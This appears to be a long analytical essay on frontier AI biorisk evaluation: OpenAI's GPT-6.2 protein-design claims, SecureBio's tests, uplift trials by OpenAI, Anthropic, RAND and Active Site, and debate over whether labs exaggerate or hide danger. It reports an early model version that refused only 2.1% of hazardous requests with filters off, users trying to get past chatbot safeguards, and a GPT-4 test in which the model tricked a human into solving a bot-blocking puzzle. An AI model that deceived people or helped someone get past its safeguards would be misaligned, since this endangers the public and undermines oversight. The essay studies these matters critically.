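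The objection about screening is sound. Suppose GPT-6.2 had produced 3,220 designs and the screening software had picked the best tenth for the laboratory. If all the rejected designs would have failed, only about 1% of the model's designs would have worked, but the published rate would still be 11%. A stricter filter would have raised the published rate without improving the model. RFdiffusion's rate has the same weakness, so the difference between 11% and 19% is a poor measure of which system designs better shapes.

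凤凰网 complains that specialised models still controlled the steps that decide success or failure. That is a fair correction to the preprint's title, but RFdiffusion's developers also used separate programs to supply sequences and screen designs. At the stage where RFdiffusion works, OpenAI replaced the specialised program with GPT-6.2, a general model that also writes code and office documents. Users can describe the protein they want in ordinary language, for example by saying how many spirals it should have. These are real achievements, even if RFdiffusion has a better record in the laboratory.

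Binding is only an early stage in making a drug. Onava's tests did not show whether the proteins would be safe, avoid other targets, or have a useful effect in the body.

OpenAI also tested its models on 14 kinds of task run entirely on computers, and they did best on these. GPT-6.2 scored 93% on predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 50% for a specialised program. On MotifBench, where a model must design a protein around a specified piece of structure, 43.7% of an internal research model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. OpenAI warned that the models might have memorised some of the benchmark answers.

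OpenAI had earlier given a reason to treat such scores cautiously. In *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), which presented proteins designed with another experimental model, the company called computational tests of protein models "often of limited value" because a better score may not make a model more useful in practice. It had therefore tested those proteins in cells.

Readers of the November 2026 announcement could easily credit GPT-6.2 with the internal model's scores. The headline refers to "GPT-6 models", and an investor or customer who sees that 43.7% beats 27.8% will naturally assume that the better model is the one on sale. The table of results lists the 43.7% without naming the model, although the article explains elsewhere that the strongest model was an internal one. OpenAI disclosed the difference, so the announcement contains no false statement, but it makes the product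 look better than the product's own scores do.

### SecureBio's view of the same model

SecureBio published its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December. OpenAI supplied the model and advised on how to get the best performance from it. SecureBio chose the methods and tested several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards.

The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, almost three times the expert baseline of 21.6%, and it also far exceeded the expert baselines on the other knowledge tests. SecureBio also gave an agent scientific papers and asked it to rebuild the biological AI tools they described. The version without safeguards achieved between 78% and 107% of the published results, depending on the task.

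However, the new model was little better than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about three percentage points higher in virology and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower in molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed, "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities".

Readers need both findings to understand the danger. The model tripled the experts' score, so it is not a mediocre biologist, but the lack of a step change suggests that it did not suddenly become dangerous. Its predecessor had already scored about 58% in virology, and in SecureBio's tests an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks.

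These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user could get. They also come from written questions and computer tasks, so human trials are needed to test whether a model helps people do laboratory work.

SecureBio's most important finding was about the safeguards. OpenAI uses separate filters to block dangerous requests and also trains the model itself to refuse them. With the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in one test of a hazardous task, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Every version had refused the task with the full safeguards on, so ordinary users would not have had access to the weakness. It still mattered because someone might find a way around the filters,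 and because OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

OpenAI made the correction before releasing the model, although the outside testers had only a few weeks. It also mentioned a related problem at the front of the system card. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse after finding that the models had become less resistant to manipulation. That may not be the problem SecureBio found. Still, a company determined to hide weak safeguards would be unlikely to disclose one in its own safety report and let an outside group publish another.

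### Did OpenAI have the protein results in time?

OpenAI almost certainly held the relevant evidence when it made its claim, which is the first part of the test for distortion. The week from 17 to 24 November was hardly long enough for Onava to make and test hundreds of proteins in two rounds and for OpenAI to analyse the results and write a preprint. oaoage also reports that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 for the study before releasing the model.

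OpenAI has held back protein results for much longer in the past. It made the main finding of its 2025 study early that year but published it in August, after repeating the work with cells from several donors and with another way of delivering the proteins. The delay made the result more reliable, and OpenAI may have had similar reasons for not publishing the 2026 protein study by the date of the system card.

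### Do the results matter for the danger rating?

The protein results look hard to reconcile with the experts' assessment. According to the announcement, the model combines knowledge from several sciences to make something new, but the experts found that it struggled to combine biological concepts creatively.

But the two tasks were very different. In the protein study, people chose the targets and supplied their structures. The model could write and run code, software discarded the weaker designs, and Onava could measure whether the remaining ones bound. The two experts gave the model no target and wanted to know whether it could come up with a dangerous idea itself. A good engineer with few original ideas might do well on the first task and badly on the second.

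OpenAI also put much more effort into drawing out the model's abilities in the protein study than in the safety test. A model that gets hundreds of attempts and a filter for its mistakes will look better than one that gets short prompts from two people. Short prompts made sense for imitating a beginner, but a low score with them doesn't show how well the model would do with as much help as the protein designers gave it. More attempts might not have changed the verdict, because they help only if a filter can tell the good ideas from the bad ones.

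The protein results are still relevant to biological danger, judging by what specialists choose to test. SecureBio included protein-design workflows among the misuse-relevant abilities it examined in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests of another model for dangerous abilities include predicting how changes to a protein affect its function.

The protein results are relevant to the risk of biological weapons, but they are weak grounds for raising OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 from High to Critical. Developing a biological weapon takes many abilities besides designing a protein that sticks to its target, and the targets in this study were medical. RFdiffusion had also been available for years and had a better success rate, so GPT-6.2 did not give skilled designers an ability they lacked. Its main advantage is that people can use it without learning specialised software. That could matter more for beginners,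 but the High rating is already defined by the help a model can give them.

### What did the system card leave out?

OpenAI seems to have left the protein study out of the card. Turner, who writes about biology and AI, went through the card's biology pages looking for unfamiliar tests. He described four, and none involved designing binding proteins. His account is selective, so the card may mention the study in passing, but he would probably have noticed an experiment with hundreds of new proteins.

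OpenAI itself published the protein results within a week, under the model's name, where any official could read them. The omission would be far more suspicious if OpenAI had kept them secret, as the makers of vilazodone did with their five failed trials. Unlike those trials, the protein results were flattering. A company that wanted officials to underestimate its model's biological skill would have had to withhold them from the public too.

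OpenAI may have withheld the two pandemic experts' findings for safety reasons, but that cannot explain why the card omits the protein study, which OpenAI evidently considered safe to publish. More likely, the preprint was unfinished, different teams wrote the two documents, or OpenAI thought the results irrelevant to its thresholds. Any of these reasons would be innocent, but OpenAI could still have added a short paragraph to the card saying that it had new laboratory results on protein design and explaining why they did not affect the rating.

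Only 18 days earlier, OpenAI had used a format with room for such a paragraph in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research. The addendum has a chapter on beneficial abilities, with headings for medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, followed by a chapter on dangerous abilities, with eight biological and chemical tests. It then describes the safeguards, including rules that limit access to trusted users. An official can see in one document what the model is supposed to be good at and ask whether the danger tests cover the same skills.

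Combining the two subjects has disadvantages. A long chapter on future medicines might make readers more tolerant of the risks in the next chapter, and a safety report could become promotional. Labeling skills as either useful or dangerous can also mislead, because many are both. The addendum includes predicting protein function among its danger tests, but in November OpenAI presented protein design as good news for science. A better format would list each skill once and discuss its benefits and dangers together.

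OpenAI had a stronger reason to write about benefits in the addendum, since biologists are GPT-Rosalind-6's intended users. The GPT-6.2 card also has to cover cybersecurity, self-improvement and alignment, which explains why it would give biology less space, but a reference to the protein study would have taken only a few lines.

The system card therefore does not meet the third part of the test. OpenAI probably omitted relevant evidence, but the omission hardly changed what a reader would conclude about the danger. The High rating and SecureBio's scores both fit a model that is very good at biology and can do some protein design. The announcement is easier to accuse of slant, because of its title and its use of the internal model's scores. But it makes a scientific claim rather than a safety claim, and it errs towards making the model look powerful.

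### Were investors the intended readers?

凤凰网 thought so. It points out that only 322 designs went to the laboratory and that a partner company ran the tests, and it suggests that the study's first readers might be investors rather than medicinal chemists. Investors did take notice. On 25 November the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网 asked in the headline of *AI制药迎强力加持* (2026) whether AI drug development had received a powerful boost.

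This is evidence about who read the announcement, and it would be the same if OpenAI had written only for scientists. The study also contains much that an investor would find confusing or disappointing, such as a lower success rate than RFdiffusion's. A preprint with laboratory data is an expensive way to reach people who will read only the headline, though it does make the headline more credible.

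Customers are at least as plausible an audience. As 凤凰网 notes, a drug company that could design proteins with an ordinary GPT-6 subscription would have less need for separate tools. Revenue from such customers would also help OpenAI's valuation, so the two motives are hard to separate.

The date also has a simple explanation. OpenAI could not easily publish a study of GPT-6.2 before announcing the model, and a week after the launch was early enough to benefit from the publicity. A financial interest was easier to identify in 2025, when OpenAI disclosed that Sam Altman had invested in Retro Biosciences, OpenAI's partner in the earlier protein study. OpenAI said its research team had formed the collaboration.

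### The model that OpenAI has not released

The pair leaves a more serious gap about the internal research model. According to OpenAI, this model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks". On MotifBench it scored about 16 percentage points higher than RFdiffusion and led GPT-6.2 by slightly more. OpenAI said almost nothing else about it, and according to oaoage, the announcement gave no release date.

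The danger ratings in the GPT-6.2 card apply to Astra and Sol, not to the separate internal model. The card's section on OpenAI's internal use covers the same two models, with controls that Mowshowitz describes as similar to those for outside users. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, so its finding of no step change can't be applied to the internal model either. No published safety report is known to cover that model.

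The lack of a report doesn't mean the model is dangerous. Its MotifBench score comes from a computer test, and GPT-6.2 designed the proteins in Onava's main experiment. A large lead on such a test might shrink in the laboratory, as OpenAI's 2025 remark implies. The public also can't misuse the model, because it has no access to it. The remaining risks are that somebody steals the model, that an employee misuses it, or that OpenAI releases something similar before outsiders have enough time to test it.

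OpenAI's earlier protein study, from 2025, used GPT-4b micro, a small model built for protein engineering and not broadly available. More than 30% of the model's first set of suggested proteins worked better than the natural version. A narrow research tool raises fewer questions than a strong general model, but in both cases a company advertised biological results from a model that outsiders could not examine.

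Funding pressure could do more harm through the timing of science announcements and safety reports than through differences in what they say. A laboratory that needs to impress investors gains by showing its best results as soon as it has them, including results from unreleased models. It gains less from publishing safety tests of those models, because nobody can buy the models yet and the test results might alarm officials. If each safety report appears only when a model goes on sale, scientific announcements will regularly appear before the safety evidence, even at a company that never withholds a result from a system card.

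Anthropic has at least begun to address unreleased models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes notes on the report's coverage of unreleased models and on a review process before a model is used internally. It also has a section on changes to Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which the company made shortly before it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. Companies may have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more, but readers can trust the next rating more if the company also shows how the model would have been rated under the old wording.

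Officials may know more about OpenAI's internal model than the public does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those summaries would cover this model's biological risks only if OpenAI had assessed them. The protein announcement would give the office a good reason to ask whether it had.

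## Biology: what controlled trials found about the danger laboratories report

SecureBio's knowledge tests cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help a beginner as much as OpenAI's High rating implies. The most direct way to find out is to give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare their results.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, often novices, and divide them at random into two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might all pick the model and do better because of their motivation. Random assignment spreads motivation and skill roughly evenly between the groups if there are enough participants.

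Anthropic measures danger against the tools available in 2023, so a new model can't seem harmless merely because last year's model was equally helpful.

Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they use a stand-in, such as a written plan or laboratory work with harmless materials. Scorers shouldn't know which participants had the model. This is hard to guarantee with written answers, because scorers may recognize a model's prose, but the problem doesn't arise when an instrument produces the result by counting living cells.

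A model can also make people worse at a task, for example by making them confident in a wrong approach. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies improvement.

Written tests and laboratory trials can lead to different conclusions about how much a model helps novices. A written test measures whether someone knows what to do, but a novice in a laboratory must also keep samples sterile, notice when cells look unhealthy and realise when the model is wrong. Laboratory work can be easier in one respect, because a novice can see that an experiment has failed and try again.

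### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to the model. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

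Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's test, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

The dispute was about that test. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find some "significant" differences by luck. With 50 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 50 would have to pass at 0.1%. OpenAI had 50 combinations (five measures, five tasks and two groups of people) and applied this correction. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

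Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test, since the study was meant to measure whether a model makes people more accurate. He thought the correction was inappropriate and led OpenAI to underreport the risk, probably by accident. He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss.

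Marcus is right about the correction, but some of his other evidence is weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so a few unusually good people in one group could have raised all five scores together. He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at one task, compared with one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

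OpenAI could have avoided the argument by naming total accuracy as its primary outcome before the trial, as drug companies must do for the FDA. Its report mentions no registered plan, but it does explain that significance tests guard against false alarms, and that in a danger test a missed warning may be much worse than a false alarm.

The words "at most" are harder to defend. OpenAI admitted that a trial with 100 participants could detect only very large effects, so the trial could not show that the true effect was mild. It may also have understated what GPT-4 could do for students, who used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards, whereas the experts had a version that answered dangerous questions directly.

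An outside study from the same period, by the American research institute RAND Corporation, was at least as reassuring. RAND had 15 teams of three plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, because they had tested planning and access to information rather than the ability to make anything. RAND also added a team that had a lot of experience with language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

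### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. They included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic added them partly because of a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

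Anthropic reported these results in the models' system card:

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

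That caution was statistically reasonable. If the ±13% describes the spread among nine people in each group, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, well above the limit of 2.8. Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's specialists, who thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, and from a long virology task, where the best of the model's five attempts scored 83%, above Anthropic's 80% warning line. Counting the best attempt is sensible in a danger test because an attacker can also try five times.

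Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed the new safeguards and might later remove them. Its public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, opened its explanation with the same admission. Anthropic's policy required the safeguards unless the company could establish that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, so uncertainty was enough to require them.

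The earlier calculation about thresholds predicts the opposite. A laboratory that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards could have pointed out that the 2.53 was below 2.8 and stopped there.

Anthropic later described the trial in slightly more alarming terms. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it wrote that people using Claude 4 models had produced plans with "substantially fewer critical failures". The system card had reported that all participants hit critical failures, meaning that even the best plan contained at least one. The post included a chart of these failures, so Anthropic changed the emphasis without hiding the result.

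### Epoch AI's critique

In an analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Ho and Berg examined Anthropic's decision soon afterwards and found the thresholds hard to understand. If the control group scores 25%, a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether a score could exceed 100%. The alternative criterion, a gain of 80 points, has the same problem because it would take the score to 105%. If 100% was the maximum, no model, however dangerous, could have shown "significant additional risk" in this trial.

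Anthropic also withheld the grading rubric. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but thought it could not explain the omission of harmless details such as the range of possible scores. They argued that laboratories have an incentive to underreport biological abilities or test them poorly, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. They would trust outside testers more.

More fundamentally, Ho and Berg questioned what the tests measure. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons argue that the main obstacles to making them are hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, and a written plan tests neither adequately. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists don't treat it as clearly more important than the other obstacles. They concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable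 amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the danger was plausible enough to largely justify Anthropic's decision.

The two conclusions are compatible, because a company can be right to take precautions against a risk that it has not shown to exist. But a company with poor tests can also truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" about a harmless model. Laboratory trials were the obvious way to find out more.

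### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest such trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

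The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these require skills like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff provided equipment and goals but no instructions. Two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them, so the judges did not know who had used a model.

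The primary outcome was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with models managed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The secondary outcomes were more favourable to the models:

- 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).
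- People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.
- The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and even the result among regular attenders would not have been statistically significant. Correcting for multiple comparisons made OpenAI's study look reassuring, and it would have made this one look more reassuring too.

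The trial is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would have required about 280 people in each group, almost four times as many as the trial had.

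After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or increased it substantially. The upper limit makes a fivefold improvement in average laboratory performance unlikely for novices using these models.

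The benefit may have been small partly because the models often gave wrong answers when people had to choose DNA fragments and materials. People with models submitted their first orders sooner, but they ordered the right materials no more often than people without them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

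A computer-based trial with models of the same generation found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

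The assignment was only partly random, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between having models and not having them. But this is unlikely to explain such a large effect. The models working alone often did better than novices using them, so much of the novices' accuracy may have come from copying good answers. Copying a good answer is enough to solve a written problem, but not to grow cells.

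Better models can't explain the difference between these two trials, since both used systems from mid-2025. The tasks probably explain much more of it. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), defined "real uplift" as occurring only when AI makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task. By that standard, neither Anthropic's flawed plans nor Zhang and colleagues' correct answers establish uplift.

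### Trials with newer models

Anthropic has continued to run written trials. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures. The average was 5.6 for people using an earlier model, Opus 4.5, and 6.6 for those using its successor, Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which is a reason not to read too much into small changes between models.

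Larger written trials are feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a 527-team trial that compared an unreleased model with existing public tools. The teams were spread over four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and three experimental groups, which would be about 44 teams per combination if they were evenly divided. Anthropic had 8 to 10 people per group in 2025.

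No known laboratory trial as large as Active Site's has tested the models of late 2026. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, citing Active Site's trial. It also suggested that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 results are consistent with this, since experts gained more than students, but the experts also had a less restricted model.

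Active Site's results are therefore a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 or Mythos 5.2 could do for a novice. A newer model might make fewer of the mistakes about materials that held people back in 2025, but it might make little difference if the main difficulty is handling cells.

### Who paid for the trials

AI developers are known to have paid for at least part of these four trials:

| Trial | Paid for by | Run by | Registered plan | Null result published | Published description |
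|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written (2024) | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Gryphon Scientific | None mentioned | Yes | "At most a mild uplift" |
| Claude, laboratory pilot (2024) | Anthropic | Anthropic | None mentioned | Yes | No evidence of uplift, but a very small trial |
| Claude 4, written (2025) | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Deloitte grading | None mentioned | Result was not null | Unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 |
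| Several models, laboratory (2025) | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No substantial increase in completion, but a modest benefit |

The 2024 laboratory pilot had only eight participants. Everyone did surprisingly well on its basic tasks, even those without Claude, so Claude could add little. Anthropic had no obvious obligation to mention such a small trial, but it did so in a post that argued for taking the danger seriously. This is evidence against the idea that it publishes only alarming results, though it may have run other trials without publishing them.

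Active Site's trial was only partly independent. Anthropic described itself as a co-sponsor, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design the trial. The Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers) and Sentinel Bio (a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics) each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

However, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or how Active Site ran it. An independent statistician assigned the participants, and the researchers registered the trial and their analysis plan. They lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group. These protections would make it hard for a funder to sway the result in either direction.

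A study that a company funds will always raise suspicions of a conflict of interest, but complete independence also has a drawback, as Walsh pointed out in 2024. Outsiders may be unable to test unreleased models or versions without safeguards. OpenAI's experts had a version without safeguards, whereas some of RAND's teams struggled to get past their chatbots' safeguards. This difference could explain why OpenAI found slightly more benefit than RAND, even if neither was biased.

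### Whether the laboratories overstated the danger

Trials inside and outside the companies roughly agree when the models are of similar age. With 2023 models, OpenAI found a small benefit for people doing written tasks and RAND found none. With mid-2025 models, Anthropic and Zhang and colleagues both found large benefits in written or computer-based work. Anthropic's ratio of 2.5 is smaller than Zhang and colleagues' 4.2, but the two aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differed. In hands-on laboratory work, neither Anthropic's pilot nor Active Site's trial found a clear benefit. The type of task therefore explains the results better than the sponsor does.

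OpenAI slightly understated the danger in 2024. A result that bore directly on its claim would have been significant under a reasonable statistical test, but OpenAI put it in a footnote and said in the summary that the uplift was mild at most. That comes close to meeting the first three parts of the test for distortion. But anyone could read the footnote, and OpenAI also warned in the report that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information.

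Funding pressure is a weak explanation for that understatement. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* quoted the technology site Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI wanted to ease its critics' concerns because policymakers were pressuring it. That would make lawmakers the intended audience. This is only a guess about motive, and routine use of a standard statistical correction explains the result at least as well.

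The uncertainty that Anthropic publicly reported in 2025 was real, because its trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. Active Site's later results suggest that the model was less useful to novices in a laboratory than the written plans implied, but Anthropic did not have those results when it decided. Anthropic also warned in the system card that written trials provide much weaker evidence than real-world scenarios would.

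The case that AI laboratories overstated the danger is stronger in early 2026. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", wording that sounds much firmer than a precaution. OpenAI had already described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Active Site's results, published at about the same time as Opus 4.6, did not show that AI let novices do much more in a laboratory.

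But these companies were describing newer models than Active Site had tested, and the trial could not exclude a substantial benefit even from the older ones. Anthropic also still said it was unsure how test results translated into the real world. It may have been too confident about novices in a laboratory, but its claims about written work were reasonable. The evidence fits real uncertainty better than deliberate exaggeration.

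There are far too few uplift trials to estimate how sponsors affect the results. Oostrom could compare hundreds of trials of the same drugs under different sponsors, whereas almost every uplift trial has used different models, tasks and participants. Even a large bias could go unnoticed in half a dozen of these trials.

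## Whether warnings of danger serve as advertising

Uplift trials are too rare to settle whether AI companies exaggerate biological danger, but many commentators have inferred an answer from the companies' motives. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that fear is "the ultimate sales pitch." Other critics suspect the companies of playing danger down to protect sales. Companies have both incentives, so it helps to look at what they have given up because of their warnings and whether those warnings held up when outsiders tested them.

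### The charge that danger sells

The advertising charge runs in four steps:

1. When a company warns that its model is dangerous, people conclude that the model is powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for powerful models.
3. Frightened lawmakers write rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't.
4. Companies know all this, so they exaggerate the danger.

Critics made an early version of the charge in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks exaggerated in hindsight. OpenAI was also about to need investors. It set up a profit-making arm in March and secured $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But nobody had much experience of such models in 2019, and a cautious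 company would also have released the full model once the harm failed to appear.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) has a better example of exaggeration. In a well-known story from the GPT-4 system card, the model tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, so the model seemed more independent than it was. The essay suggests that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can’t buy". The omission slants the story in the direction one would expect if it were advertising, though the essay's explanation of the motive is only a guess.

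A warning does not always make a model sound better. A model that can break into well-defended computers must be skilled, but one that lies to its users may just be badly made, and few customers would pay extra for it.

There is also little evidence that investors reward warnings. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reported in June that bankers wanted AI companies to tone down their warnings before selling shares. The site is little known and its report needs confirmation, but it fits Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's registration document played down existential risk. If warnings reliably attracted investors, a document written for investors would probably include more of them.

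Even if warnings attract money, they aren't necessarily exaggerated. A company whose model is dangerous gets the same publicity by telling the truth.

### Regulatory capture

The best-known critic of the companies' political motives is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's chief adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

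Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge too, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. At least one state law supports them. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every start-up. A company trying to burden its small competitors would want a much lower threshold.

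Federal rules could still benefit the leading companies. In November 2026 Amodei proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training, and Sacks again called it regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Google's participation makes a shortage of money a less likely explanation, but all three could gain from rules that made it harder for other companies to catch up.

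In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). That is a reasonable challenge to companies that warn of danger, since a company that slows down alone gets no favourable rules for it. But a sincere company might refuse because a careless rival would overtake it. Sacks isn't a neutral judge of the danger either, having told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

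Some critics believe that warnings of danger help to prevent regulation, as an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with talk of possible future risks. This strategy could explain why Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish little on harms such as addictive features and medical errors, but fear of lawsuits could explain it equally well.

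Sacks expects the warnings to produce regulation, but according to the Montreal article they will prevent it. Anyone who accepts both accounts can explain whatever lawmakers do. ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that, as of mid-September 2026, neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the companies' appeals. If the companies wanted federal rules, their warnings had not yet produced them.

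### The charge that companies hide danger

The opposite charge is that a company short of cash would prefer not to discover that its model is dangerous. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, a high danger rating requires extra safeguards, which cost money, delay the launch and annoy users. The rating may also attract the attention of a government that can restrict sales. The company can avoid the discovery by testing half-heartedly, or it can change its own policy so that a high rating no longer requires the extra safeguards.

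OpenAI's policy allows such a change if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, in which case "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. OpenAI would face the most pressure to use the exception when a rival was taking its customers, which is also when it would most need to impress investors. However, the line permits weaker safeguards without requiring them, and OpenAI published it where critics could object.

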